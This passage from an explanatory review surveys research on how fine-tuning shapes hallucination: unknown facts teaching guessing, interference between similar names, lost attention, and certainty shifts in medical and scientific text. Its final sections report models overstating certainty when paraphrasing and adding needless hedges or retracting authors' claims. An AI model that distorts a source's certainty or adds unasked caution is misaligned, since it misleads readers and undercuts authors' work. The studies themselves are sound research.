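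The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. Accuracy on a separate set of questions peaked after five to ten passes through the training set, when the model had learned most of the known facts and only a few of the unknown ones. Stopping training at that point, called early stopping, avoided most of the harm, and removing the unknown facts from the training set then made almost no difference. After 50 passes, the unknown facts clearly reduced accuracy, and a larger share of them reduced it more. Models trained for just as long on the known facts alone lost very little accuracy, so long training by itself doesn't explain the harm.

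The relation between learning unknown facts and later errors was close to a straight line. Gekhman and colleagues fitted this equation to test accuracy, in percent, after every pass:

$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{|D|}$$

Here $N_{\text{known}}$ and $N_{\text{unknown}}$ are the numbers of known and unknown training facts that the model has learned to answer correctly, and $|D|$ is the size of the training set. The equation accounts for 86% of the variation in accuracy. If half the training set consists of unknown facts, learning all of them lowers the predicted accuracy by about 4.2 points. With such a set, measured accuracy fell from 43.0% at early stopping to 38.8% at the end of training, a drop of 4.2 points.

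Training on one category at a time shows where the errors came from:

| Category used for training | All test questions: early stopping → 50 passes | Highly known test questions: early stopping → 50 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 40.5% → 40.0% | 98.7% → 98.4% |
| Maybe known | 43.6% → 43.2% | 98.4% → 97.5% |
| Weakly known | 39.2% → 35.4% | 95.0% → 73.5% |
| Unknown | 37.5% → 25.8% | 95.6% → 55.8% |

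After full training on unknown facts, a model failed nearly half the questions it had previously answered correctly every time. The best training set was made up of facts the model got right only some of the time, rather than the facts it knew best. Training on these made it more reliable on similar facts, with almost no loss of accuracy on others.

The model also got worse at kinds of question that were not in its training. For example, training it on the locations of unfamiliar places made it worse at naming the founders of companies. The largest drop was 6 points on untrained kinds of question, compared with 14 on the kinds it was trained on. Gekhman and colleagues took the wider decline as a sign that the model had learned a general tendency to answer without knowledge. They did not test whether it had lost the old facts or still had them but failed to produce them.

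Their experiment covered one model and very short answers, but Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) reproduced the pattern with two Qwen 2.5 models and Llama 3.1 8B in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*. In the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, accuracy on highly known facts outside the training set peaked at 93% and then fell by about 15 points as the model learned 8,000 unknown facts. Without the unknown facts, it stayed at about 96%. These results show that the pattern isn't peculiar to PaLM 2, though they aren't an independent replication because Gekhman worked on both studies.

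### What a model falls back on

If fine-tuning teaches a model to guess, changing the answers to unfamiliar training questions should change the guesses. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, using Llama 2 7B. They reasoned that a model can't easily learn the right answer to each unfamiliar training question, but can still lower its loss with one "blind guess" that suits them all:

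$$P_{\text{unf}} = \arg\min_{P} \sum_{i \in \mathcal{D}_{\text{unf}}} \mathcal{L}(P, s_i)$$

Here $\mathcal{D}_{\text{unf}}$ is the set of unfamiliar training examples, $s_i$ is the training answer to example $i$, and $P$ is a set of answer probabilities that is the same for every question. In supervised fine-tuning, the loss is lowest when $P$ matches how often each answer occurs among the unfamiliar examples. For tervadine, $P$ would be the usual spread of doses in training answers about unfamiliar drugs.

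The cleanest test compared two models trained on multiple-choice questions with options A to D. The correct answers to unfamiliar questions were spread evenly over all four letters in the first model's training set, but split evenly between B and C in the second's. Both models favoured the correct letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model drifted towards equal odds on all four letters and the second towards an even split between B and C. The training sets differed only in their unfamiliar questions, so those must have caused the difference.

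Kang and colleagues then trained models on trivia questions. As the test questions became less familiar, a model trained on the true answer to every question gave more wrong answers, while a model trained to answer "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions gave that answer more often. A third model was trained on "I don't know" just as often, but for randomly chosen questions, and how often it gave that answer didn't depend on how familiar the test question was. So a model can learn when to abstain if it is trained to say "I don't know" to the questions that are unfamiliar to it.

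In an experiment by Gekhman and colleagues, training a model to say "I don't know" led it to give far fewer wrong answers but also to withhold some right ones. They relabelled the half of the training set that was beyond the model's knowledge with "I don't know". With early stopping, the model answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right, so it answered about 36% of all questions correctly and 22% incorrectly. Without the relabelling, it answered 43% correctly and 57% incorrectly. With the relabelling, the model's accuracy on the questions it answered also no longer fell with longer training.

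Reinforcement learning alone didn't remove guessing, although Goldberg's argument might suggest it would. Kang and colleagues gave a model 2 points for a right answer to a four-option question and took away 3 for a wrong one, so a random guess was worth −1.75 points on average. The model learned to guess on unfamiliar questions when they also took away 3 points for abstaining, and to abstain when there was no penalty for it.

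The models that assign such scores can guess too. For longer texts, Kang and colleagues trained reward models to predict how factual an answer was. One learned from GPT-3.5's answers, which often contained correct facts that it had no means of checking, and it gave unfamiliar material far too much credit. Another learned from answers by its own starting model, which were mostly wrong on unfamiliar topics, so it learned to score such topics low. The table gives the average share of facts that an automatic checker judged true in the texts of the resulting models:

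| Training | Biographies | Book and film plots |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 47% | 45% |
| Plus reinforcement learning, reward model trained on GPT-3.5's answers | 53% | 54% |
| Plus reinforcement learning, reward model trained on its own starting model's answers | 64% | 80% |

The last method mainly removed false facts, often by making the text less detailed.

Evidence from inside fine-tuned models offers some further support for the idea that they learn to guess blindly. Models weigh the words they have read through a mechanism called attention, and *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) finds that training on new facts weakens a model's attention to the key names in a question. The less an answer depends on the name in the question, the more it resembles a guess that would suit any name. The harm was most severe when every training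 fact of a given type was new, as might happen when a company trains a model on its own products.

### New names in a specialist field

Porwal and colleagues (2026) studied that situation in *Evaluating Hallucinations in Domain-Adapted Large Language Models*. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model on the documentation of Lamini, a software library that was probably too new to appear in its pre-training. The dataset had only 1,260 questions and answers. On test questions that closely resembled the training questions, GPT-4 graded about 80% of the model's answers as correct. The model's answers averaged 86 words, compared with 48 in the reference answers, and contained more technical terms (2.4 each, compared with 1.6), though not more per word.

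The model did much worse when Porwal and colleagues checked whether it had learned what the library's functions do. They tested it on 39 names of functions and parameters. It correctly described 20 of the 23 with self-explanatory names, such as "cancel_job", but only three of the 16 with less obvious names, such as "test_cache". For those it had described correctly, they then described a task and asked which function would do it. The model named nine of the 20 with self-explanatory names and none of the other three. Even for those nine, it relied more on the names being self-explanatory than on its training, since it could pick only one of them out from a list of similar invented names.

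The score of zero for uncommon names rests on three functions, because functions that failed the description test were not tested further. The model also saw the data only four times, and Gekhman and colleagues found that models need much longer than that to learn unknown facts. So the result is better evidence that brief fine-tuning teaches few new facts than that it teaches guessing. Some of the errors look like guesses, though. When asked whether Lamini could handle audio and video, the model replied that Lamini could do so "effectively", but according to the reference answer, the library was not designed for video.

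### Errors that guessing does not explain

If the behaviour-cloning argument is right, training on any unknown fact should do harm, whatever the fact looks like, because it rewards the model for answering without knowledge. Kaplan and colleagues tested this and found that new facts about made-up places damaged old knowledge far more when the names resembled real ones than when they were random strings. The models learned both sets completely, and training rewarded answering equally in both cases, so a habit of guessing can't account for the difference.

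Fine-tuning can also make a model less reliable on facts it already knew, even when the training contains no unknown ones. Li, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Gradual Learning*, trained Qwen2 7B and Llama 3 8B only on facts that the models sometimes got right. Afterwards, 21% of Qwen2's highly known facts had dropped to a lower category, as had 14% of Llama 3's. Some facts change category by chance whenever a model is retested, but Li and colleagues attribute much of the movement to the fine-tuning. Gekhman and colleagues had seen almost no such loss in PaLM 2.

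These results concern questions that a model could once answer. The guessing account remains convincing for questions that the model could never answer, which Kang and colleagues tested, because changing the training answers changed the model's default answers. A specialist model can make both kinds of error. It may invent a dose for a drug that was not in its training data, and it may give the wrong dose for a drug it used to get right. Behaviour cloning explains the first error well, but the second needs an explanation based on how new facts disturb those already in the weights.

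## How learning new facts damages old ones

A fine-tuned model might give the wrong dose for a drug it used to get right, which guessing doesn't explain. Kaplan and colleagues argue that such errors come from interference. A model stores its facts in the same weights, so learning a new fact also alters old ones, especially similar ones. Their experiments support this explanation well for short facts about places, but it is less clear how much of the damage in real specialist models comes from interference.

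### Two phases of training

In their main experiment, Kaplan and colleagues trained the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 on 8,000 facts it already knew well and 8,000 it did not know. The facts were of four kinds, such as which country a place is in and what language a book is written in. They left other facts of the same kinds that the model knew well out of the training, to measure how much old knowledge it kept.

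In the first one or two passes through the data, the model mainly learned the format of the answers. It got nearly all the known training questions right, and its accuracy on the held-out facts peaked at 93%. Accuracy then fell 15 points as the model learned the unknown facts, and levelled off once few of them were left. Training on the known facts alone caused no such fall, so practice with the format did not cause it. The larger models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, ended at 85–86% when trained with the unknown facts and 95–97% without them.

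Accuracy fell more on facts the models knew less securely. On facts that the starting model got right with some prompts and not others, it fell from about 63% to 45% in Llama 3.1 8B and from 68% to 49% in Qwen 2.5 7B. Training on known facts also did some harm. The smallest model knew some facts very weakly, answering only 15–17% of questions about them correctly. Training on well-known facts alone cut this to 4–5%, while the mixture with unknown facts left it at about 14%. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that practice on easy facts may make it harder for a model to recall facts it barely knows.

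Ordinary training data had a milder effect. Kaplan and colleagues also trained the smallest model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and answers. Accuracy on 229 questions that tested old knowledge rose from 82.1% to 86.9% and then fell to 79.5%. The final score was 7.4 points below the peak but only 2.6 points, or six questions, below the starting score.

### Three explanations and a test

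Kaplan and colleagues considered three explanations for the forgetting:

- **Cloned answering behaviour.** The model has picked up a habit of guessing. Any unknown fact should then do similar harm.
- **Lack of capacity.** New facts use up limited space and push out old ones. The harm should depend on how many facts the model learns, whatever they are about.
- **Interference.** New facts disturb old facts about similar things. The harm should depend on the resemblance between them.

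To distinguish between these explanations, they taught the model which country each made-up place was in. Some places had realistic names made by combining pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". They varied the number of new facts from 1,000 to a million, and the model learned all of them in every case.

Learning a million facts about realistic place names lowered accuracy on old facts by 39 points, while facts about random identifiers lowered it by no more than 4, even at a million. When Kaplan and colleagues replaced the real countries in the answers with invented names or random labels, the drops barely changed, at 38 to 41 points for realistic place names and about 4 for random identifiers.

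They then made names of intermediate kinds by replacing one or two pieces of a realistic name with random ones. Before any fine-tuning, they measured how closely the model's internal representation of each kind of name matched its representations of real cities, on a scale where 1 means that they point in the same direction. The table shows what happened after 10,000 new facts of each kind:

| Invented name | Similarity to real cities | Loss of accuracy on old facts |
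|---|---|---|
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Realistic name with two random pieces | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Realistic name with one random piece | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Realistic name | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

These results are strong evidence against a simple lack of capacity, since a million facts take up space whatever the places are called. They are also evidence against a general habit of guessing, though a model might still learn to guess only about things that look like place names. But the internal representations of real places changed too, which guessing alone would not require. They drifted by about 5% during the first pass in both conditions. The drift then grew to about 11% with realistic names but stayed at about 5% with random identifiers.

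### A memory in which facts overlap

To explain why resemblance matters, Kaplan and colleagues treat the model as an associative memory, which links each subject to an answer. The subject has a vector called a key, $k_x$, and each possible answer $y$ has a vector $u_y$. One matrix, $W$, holds all the links:

$$W = \sum_x u_{f(x)}k_x^\top, \qquad s_y(x) = u_y^\top W k_x$$

Here $f(x)$ is the stored answer for subject $x$, and $s_y(x)$ is the score of answer $y$ when someone asks about $x$. The model gives the answer with the highest score. Learning that a new subject has answer $a$ changes the scores for an old subject by approximately

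$$\Delta s_y(x_{\text{old}}) = \eta\,\langle u_y,\,u_a-\bar u\rangle\,\langle k_{\text{new}},\,k_{\text{old}}\rangle$$

The step size $\eta$ sets how far training moves the weights, and $\bar u$ is the average of the answer vectors, weighted by the probabilities the model gave the answers before the step. Angle brackets denote an inner product, which measures how much two vectors point the same way. The first inner product gives the strength of the push towards an answer, and the second determines how much of that push reaches the old subject.

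Suppose a model scores Italy 1.0 and Greece 0.7 as Milan's country, and then learns that Bergadena is in Greece. If the step size is 0.5, the first bracket is 1 and the two places' keys have an overlap of 0.7, Milan's score for Greece rises by 0.5 × 1 × 0.7 = 0.35 to 1.05, and the model now places Milan in Greece. If the new place instead has a random identifier whose overlap with Milan is only 0.1, the score rises by 0.05 and Italy still scores higher. These numbers are invented, and one fact would normally have a much smaller effect.

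Over many new facts, the pushes partly cancel but still leave a random disturbance. Kaplan and colleagues estimate the chance of forgetting an old fact as

$$\Pr[\text{forget}] \approx g\!\left(\frac{m}{\eta\sqrt{S/d}}\right), \qquad S=\sum_j \langle k_j,\,k_{\text{old}}\rangle^2$$

where $m$ is the lead of the right answer before fine-tuning, $d$ is the number of dimensions in the vectors, $j$ runs over the new facts and $g$ is a decreasing function. Forgetting therefore becomes more likely as the new facts grow more numerous or more similar to the old one. It also becomes more likely when the right answer had only a narrow lead, which fits the heavier losses among half-known facts.

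The formula simplifies by holding the keys fixed, although the experiments show that they move, and Kaplan and colleagues use it only to predict which conditions cause more forgetting. Even that prediction is wrong if one uses the similarities in the table as the overlaps. A million random identifiers with an average similarity of 0.45 give $S$ a value of at least 200,000, while ten thousand realistic names can give at most 10,000, because no similarity exceeds 1. The formula then predicts more forgetting from the identifiers, but they caused a loss of at most 4 points, and the names caused a loss of 10.

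*When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) suggests a reason. Its model of memory divides each key into a part common to all subjects and a part specific to each subject. The common part pushes all old facts in the same direction, but the pushes largely cancel if the new answers are spread over the whole range of possibilities. Kaplan and colleagues had spread their answers fairly evenly over countries. Much of the 0.45 may therefore be a harmless similarity that all the names share, though neither group tested this.

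### Whether the old facts are gone

When the new answers all come from one part of the range, the pushes no longer cancel, and the model can lose old facts and then recover some of them. Palit and colleagues trained a small model on two sets of invented biographies, then fine-tuned it on new people whose answers overlapped with those of only one set. Recall of the other set collapsed before the model had learned the new facts. It then partly recovered, although the model never saw the old facts again, which shows that much of the knowledge had survived. Recall later declined slowly.

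When the new answers overlapped with both sets, recall of both declined slowly and steadily. The forgetting that Kaplan and colleagues saw looks more like this lasting kind, because accuracy did not recover and the representations of old places shifted relative to one another instead of moving together.

*Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) also distinguishes a model's behaviour from the information it retains. The researchers trained models on sequences from an artificial grammar, then fine-tuned them on sequences made without some of its rules. The models' old behaviour faded well before the information inside them deteriorated. A drop in accuracy soon after fine-tuning is therefore weak evidence that a model has lost the facts.

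Learning new facts doesn't always disturb old ones much. In *Rote Learning Considered Useful* (2025), a model's representations of old facts barely changed when it learned new ones, and they changed even less for kinds of fact unrelated to the training.

### Less attention to the name in the question

An earlier paper, *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction* (Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan, 2024), proposed that training on poorly known facts teaches a model to attend less to the name in the question. If the model knows little about a person, the name does little to help it predict the person's job. The word "occupation" helps more, because it makes common jobs such as "actor" likely. Training strengthens this shortcut, and the model then uses it for people it knows better.

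To test how the popularity of training subjects affects accuracy, researchers built two training sets with the same three kinds of question and the same three answers ("USA", "soccer" and "actor"). One set asked about well-known subjects, such as Chrysler, and the other about obscure ones. On test questions with different answers, models trained on the well-known subjects scored 44.5% and those trained on the obscure ones scored 37.4%. The starting model scored 20.1% without fine-tuning, so training on obscure subjects still helped, but less. The gap between the two sets was widest on questions about less popular subjects. In Llama 7B, attention to the subject's name was also lower after training on obscure subjects than after training on well-known ones.

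Ghosal and colleagues proved that in a one-layer model, changing only the attention can produce wrong answers while the stored facts stay intact. The more weakly a fact is stored, the smaller the change needed to suppress it.

In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026), Dang, Hu and colleagues ran a more controlled test. They invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, a death year, a field of study and a university. They first taught a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model the facts about 2,000 of them. They then fine-tuned it either on questions about these known people, or on the same set with the questions of one kind replaced by questions about the remaining, unknown people.

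Average accuracy on the affected kind of question fell from 54% to 25% for known people left out of fine-tuning. It fell by only about 1.5 points on the other three kinds, for which the fine-tuning data still included examples about known people. Accuracy on real-world questions fell from 20% to between 14% and 18%, depending on which kind of fact was new. Larger models were also vulnerable. A 32-billion-parameter model lost about three quarters of its accuracy on the affected kind after one pass through the fine-tuning data.

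As the share of unknown facts rose, both accuracy and attention to the person's name fell. Dang and colleagues then penalised changes in the output of the attention layers during training, which substantially reduced the damage. This suggests that changes in attention contribute to the errors. But on real-world questions, the penalty helped preserve accuracy even though attention to the name fell further, so reduced attention to the name can't be the whole explanation.

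The damage spread mainly through similar wording. In one example, the model learned from unknown people to answer whether someone's birth year is an odd number. Dang and colleagues made variants of 12 such tasks and compared the average losses:

| Test question | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|
| Same as in training | 26% |
| Similar words, same meaning | 19% |
| Similar words, different meaning (for example, "even" for "odd") | 17% |
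| Different words, same meaning | 7% |
| Different words, different meaning | 6% |

This finding is hard to reconcile with the experiment on invented places. Kaplan and colleagues used the same question wording for realistic names and random identifiers, but only the realistic names caused much damage. If shared wording were enough to spread errors, the identifiers should have caused much damage too. Perhaps unusual identifiers keep a model's attention on the name, but Kaplan and colleagues did not measure attention. In the experiment with invented people, the known and unknown names came from the same lists, so interference between similar names may have contributed to the damage.

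Teaching the new facts at an earlier stage of training doesn't necessarily avoid the problem. Dang and colleagues also put the questions and answers into ordinary next-word training. When the birth years were new, accuracy on known birth years fell from 66% to 56%. With ten times as much data, and therefore many more weight updates, accuracy was 13%, compared with 82% when all the facts were known. This is relevant to the scientific models SciLitLLM and S1-Base, which had extra next-word training and lost the most support in survey papers, though nobody has shown that new facts caused their losses.

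### How one mechanism produces sound and false inferences

New facts can also mislead a model about other new facts. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found in *Generalization or Hallucination?* that the same ability lets models draw both sound and false conclusions from new facts. Suppose a model learns that Alice lives in Paris and speaks French, and that Raul lives in Paris. It may reasonably infer that Raul speaks French. If it learns instead that Alice lives in Paris and codes in Java, it may infer that Raul codes in Java, which doesn't follow.

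Huang and colleagues tested five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on 100 invented people in five groups of 20. Everyone in a group shared two facts, such as a city and a language, but the training data gave the second fact for only four of them. For the other 16, the researchers had the model rank ten candidate answers and checked the position of the one that fitted the pattern, with 0 as the top rank.

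When the pairs matched real cities and languages, the average rank was between 0 and 0.13. When the pairs were arbitrary, such as a sport and a style of music, the average rank was below 2 in 17 of 20 cases, so the models had usually learned the false pattern too. One of the other three cases had an average rank of 4.55, no better than chance. Huang and colleagues reported the best of six training speeds for each model and type of pair, so the results are better evidence of what models can learn than of what they usually learn.

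Their mathematical explanation covers only a model with one layer. In such a model, training favours weights that reuse a few patterns over weights that store every fact separately. The answer that fits the pattern then leads its rivals by at least

$$\min\left(\sqrt{m_{\text{train}}/m_{\text{test}}},\,1\right)$$

where $m_{\text{train}}$ is the number of people in a group whose second fact appears in training and $m_{\text{test}}$ is the number for whom it is missing. With four and 16 people, the lead is at least 0.5, compared with at least 1 for facts in the training data. Even one example makes it positive, and nothing in the formula depends on whether one fact causes the other.

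A model might learn that four new drugs are weekly injections that can damage the liver. If it then learns of a fifth weekly injection, it may infer that this drug can damage the liver too. That inference could be sound if all five drugs work the same way, but not if they just happen to share a schedule.

### What follows for specialist text

Specialist vocabularies are full of similar names. Imatinib and dasatinib are both cancer drugs of the same broad class, and BRCA1 and BRCA2 are different genes. If interference works for such terms as it does for places, a model that learns about many new drugs should forget more about similarly named drugs it already knew than about unrelated subjects. Stock phrases such as "the recommended dose is" could spread the damage further. A company's internal product codes should do less harm than new scientific terms if they don't resemble anything the model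 has already learned.

The idea that similar names cause interference in medicine is inferred from experiments on places and invented people, and no study has tested it directly. Similar medical names often reflect real similarities, which may help a model learn as well as confuse it. The medical models that Ren and colleagues tested mostly improved on exam questions, so any interference there did not outweigh the benefits. A direct test could teach one copy of a model facts about new drugs under realistic names, teach another copy the same facts under random codes, and then compare how much each still gets right about old drugs.

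## How training on specialist prose changes vocabulary and certainty

A model trained on specialist text can learn its vocabulary and tone without learning what the terms mean or how strong the evidence is. In *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models*, Darin Keng and Zhewei Sun compared a medical model with a general one. The medical model was no better at defining medical terms, and it was much more likely to call everyday words jargon.

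### Understanding terms and recognising jargon

The medical model was Llama-3.1-8B-UltraMedical. Its developers trained it with supervised fine-tuning on biomedical questions and answers, then with preference tuning. Tsinghua C3I Lab's model page, *Llama 3.1 8B UltraMedical*, reports a score of 76.8 on a collection of medical benchmarks, compared with 71.4 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Meta's general-purpose version.

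Keng and Sun tested the same two models on terms from patients' records. To test understanding, they showed each model a term in its original sentence and asked it to pick the right definition from five. The wrong options defined similar things, such as other major blood vessels for "aorta". To test recognition, they asked each model whether a layperson would probably fail to understand the term. Half the terms counted as jargon.

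| Task | Chance | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | UltraMedical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding a term | 20% | 76.1% (73.8–78.2) | 74.1% (71.8–76.3) |
| Recognising jargon | 50% | 58.8% (57.0–60.6) | 53.1% (51.3–54.9) |

The 95% confidence intervals in brackets overlap for understanding, and the gap shrank to 0.3 points when Keng and Sun removed "You are a clinical assistant" from the prompt. The result is therefore weak evidence that UltraMedical understands terms less well, but it gives no sign that the medical training helped. The general model's lead in recognising jargon is more reliable, since it held with all five wordings of the prompt.

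UltraMedical and the general model disagreed on whether 565 terms were jargon, and UltraMedical was wrong about 368 of them. It called 563 of the 565 jargon. Of these, 367 were everyday words, such as "elevated" and "vaccination", and 196 were jargon that the general model had missed, such as "dressings" in the sense of wound coverings. UltraMedical's errors therefore seem to come from a lower threshold for calling a word jargon rather than from lost knowledge.

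UltraMedical also assigned higher confidence to its errors. On the errors it alone made, the average gap between its scores for "yes" and "no" was 3.04, compared with 1.64 for the general model. If those were the only possible replies, the gaps would correspond to probabilities of about 95% and 84% for the wrong answer. On both tasks, UltraMedical's high-confidence answers were correct less often than its confidence implied, and the general model was better calibrated.

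Some of the 367 errors are debatable, however. Every term in the test came from a dataset in which medical experts had marked words that people with no more than a seventh-grade education might not understand. Keng and Sun reclassified a term as everyday if its medical definition was close to a non-medical one in the online dictionary Wiktionary. When a model labels such a word jargon, its answer matches the experts' original judgement, which may help to explain why both models scored so close to chance. The labels don't affect the finding that the two models differ in which words they call jargon.

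### The same parts with different weights

To find out where the difference came from, Keng and Sun split each model's answers into contributions from 1,056 parts of the network. Of these, 1,024 are attention heads, which carry information between words, and 32 are blocks that process each word's representation separately. The model picks the answer with the highest score, and the scores are a sum over the parts:

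$$\text{scores} = \sum_{j=1}^{1056} w_j\,(U_Y \cdot C_j)$$

Here $C_j$ is the output of part $j$, $U_Y$ converts that output into a score for each possible answer, and $w_j$ is the part's weight, which is 1 in an unaltered model. The sum lets researchers work out which answer each part gives the highest score and how accurate that part would be on its own.

The same four parts were the most accurate at choosing definitions in both models. In the general model, one attention head scored 75.5% by itself, almost as much as the whole network. Keng and Sun concluded that medical training had changed how strongly existing parts contribute, without moving the knowledge elsewhere. This conclusion is less certain for recognising jargon, because the two models had none of their five most accurate parts in common, although their full rankings were fairly similar. The method also misses indirect effects,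 in which one part changes what a later part receives.

Keng and Sun then used 1,200 examples to adjust the weights $w_j$, leaving the rest of the network unchanged. UltraMedical's accuracy at recognising jargon rose from 53.1% to 56.1%, which closed about half the gap with the unaltered general model. The same procedure lowered the general model's accuracy by one point. In UltraMedical, the new weights almost switched off two parts that pushed everyday words towards "jargon". Those two parts are among the most accurate at choosing definitions, so a model may use some of the same parts to work out what a term means and to detect that it looks specialised. They fitted the weights separately for each task and did not test whether one set could work for both.

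Some of this sensitivity to jargon isn't specific to medicine. One attention head in the general model scored 76.9% alone at recognising jargon from materials science, compared with 73.9% for the whole model. The same head scored 50.5% on ordinary reading-comprehension questions. So a general model can already detect specialist wording, and fine-tuning could strengthen that response without teaching the model any medicine.

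All this evidence comes from one medical model, and the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of medical text. UltraMedical may not have been built from the general model. Its documentation says it builds on Llama-3.1-8B, Meta's name for the version that has only been pre-trained, and *UltraMedical* (2024) describes starting from such versions of the earlier Llama 3. Some of the differences may therefore come from Meta's instruction tuning. UltraMedical's preference tuning may also have contributed, since reward models can favour jargon.

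Specialist training can also teach a model what terms mean. *It's All Training* (2026) reports fine-tuning a 600-million-parameter model on text generated from telecommunications standards and Wikipedia articles. The model's accuracy on a telecommunications test rose from 41.6% to 56.7%. Before this training, it tended to invent plausible but wrong expansions of acronyms, and much of the improvement came from expanding them correctly. Such a small model probably had more to learn than Llama did.

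Nor does medical training always make a model overconfident. Saukkoriipi, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records*, gave models the records of 183 patients and asked multiple-choice questions about them:

| Gemma 3 → MedGemma | Accuracy | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 72.5% → 73.9% | 0.238 → 0.156 |
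| 27 billion parameters | 94.1% → 93.7% | 0.045 → 0.193 |

The smaller medical model was better calibrated than its general counterpart. The larger one was much worse because it was underconfident, with an average confidence 19 points below its accuracy.

### How rewriting turns "may" into "is"

Models now write or rephrase much of the text that other models learn from, so its tone can change before fine-tuning begins. UltraMedical, for example, used answers written by GPT-4 Turbo. If the model that writes or rephrases an answer drops a "may", the model trained on it learns the bolder claim.

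In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how often rewriting changes the certainty of a text. They gave five models 397 one-sentence scientific findings to paraphrase or to rewrite in the style of The New York Times. The models also paraphrased 800 sentences from radiology reports and simplified them for patients. GPT-5.4 mini then judged whether each original or its rewrite sounded more certain, without being told which was which. Its judgements were closer to the human consensus than a typical person's, though people often disagreed with one another.

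| Task | Share of rewrites that changed the certainty |
|---|---|
| Paraphrasing scientific findings | 37.5–64.0% |
| Rewriting scientific findings as news | 44.3–75.3% |
| Paraphrasing radiology sentences | 24.3–38.3% |
| Simplifying radiology sentences | 12.5–26.8% |

Three of the five models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Qwen3 8B, raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it, both on scientific findings and in radiology. Llama 3.3 70B raised and lowered certainty equally often on scientific findings but lowered it more often in radiology. One radiology report gave a lung disease as one possible explanation for extra space behind the breastbone, but Qwen3's paraphrase presented it as the cause. Journalistic convention explains some of the changes in the news task, but published news versions of the same findings changed the certainty only 24% of the time.

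Repeated rewriting can add to the problem. When Claude Haiku 4.5 paraphrased radiology sentences, it raised the certainty of 20% of them in the first round. After five rounds, each paraphrasing the previous version, the figure was 40%. With scientific findings, most of the change came in the first round.

Belem and colleagues also told the models to keep the meaning, add nothing unsupported and preserve the original certainty. With these instructions, the share of paraphrased scientific findings with altered certainty fell only from 51% to 40%, although increases and decreases became about equally common. The cause of the changes remains unclear. A test found no meaningful link between whether a model already accepted a claim and whether it strengthened that claim.

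Fine-tuning on rewritten text would pass such changes on to the new model. Suppose doctors write "may" in 60 of 100 comparable sentences and "is" in the other 40. If a rewriting model changes 15 of the 60 to "is", a model that fits the new text perfectly will write "is" 55% of the time. It will sound more certain than the doctors although the evidence is the same. This might contribute to the more assertive wording that Abu Ahmad and colleagues found in some scientific models, but nobody has traced the effect from rewritten text to a fine-tuned model.

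*It's All Training* provides more direct evidence that models learn expressions of doubt from their training text. It describes four models trained from scratch on worked reasoning that included symbols for "certain" and "uncertain". In the three larger models, answers were less factual when the "uncertain" symbols dominated. The smallest model, with 56 million parameters, also learned to express doubt, but its symbols had no relation to accuracy.

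*Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) describes fine-tuning models to add hedges that match their uncertainty, with little change to their answers.

### Doubts that the source does not raise

A model writing in an expert style can also be too cautious. In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to revise 77 paragraphs from computer science papers that predated ChatGPT, so that the paragraphs would hold up under peer review. The researchers counted qualifications that had no basis in the material the model had received. In paragraphs about results, the original text contained 0.04 of these per 100 words, compared with 0.08 in revisions by Claude Opus 5.5, 0.47 in those by GPT-5.5 and 1.30 in those by GPT-6-astra.

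GPT-6-astra also retracted 7.9% of the authors' claims, while no other model retracted more than 1%. Other recent GPT models retracted claims more often after writing their own critical review of the paragraph. In one case, the claim that a network "has better stability properties" became a statement beginning "we therefore do not claim".

How often models added such doubts depended heavily on the wording of the request. They added almost none when asked only to polish a paragraph, more when the prompt asked for scientific accuracy or for text that would pass review, and the most when it mentioned concerns a reviewer was likely to raise.

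Much of GPT-6-astra's caution about the authors' claims was justified. Two doctoral students compared 58 claims with the full papers and found that the model had changed 48 of them. Both judged 28 of the changes warranted and 10 unnecessary. The qualifications that models added were less useful. The students checked 60 of these, from three models, and both judged 36 redundant, 16 warranted and 3 wrong.

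Models can write more cautiously even when the prompt doesn't mention reviewers. When Belem and colleagues had the full-sized GPT-5.4 rewrite scientific findings as news, it stated 31% of them with less certainty and 15% with more. The choice of rewriting model and prompt could therefore make training answers more or less certain, even if the source texts are the same.

Forbidding caution can cause other errors. In *A Harness Reducing over-Defensive Writing in Agents by Isolating Objections* (Chang, 2026), GPT-6.1 Sol expanded 25 business drafts into reports, and a model judge counted 59 needless defensive claims in them. No human checked the judge's counts. Adding the instruction "Avoid defensive writing" cut the defensive claims to seven but raised the number of unsupported facts from two to 51. In another version, a separate copy of the model first chose which objections deserved an answer,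 and the writing model received only those. The resulting reports had two needless defensive claims and no unsupported facts.

Developers who use model judges to select training answers may also favour one kind of caution over another. Liao and colleagues found that deleting the unsupported qualifications lowered two AI reviewers' overall scores by 0.8 points out of 10, though the deletions may have removed some content too. Four human readers found GPT-6-astra's defensive versions harder to read than its polished ones. By contrast, *Style over Substance?* (2026) found that adding ordinary hedges to confident rewrites of 504 papers lowered the scores from all three AI reviewers tested. Perhaps a qualification that answers a likely objection looks rigorous to an AI reviewer, while scattered uses of "perhaps" and "possibly" only make the claims look weaker.

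## Whether personas or fine-tuning itself causes the loss

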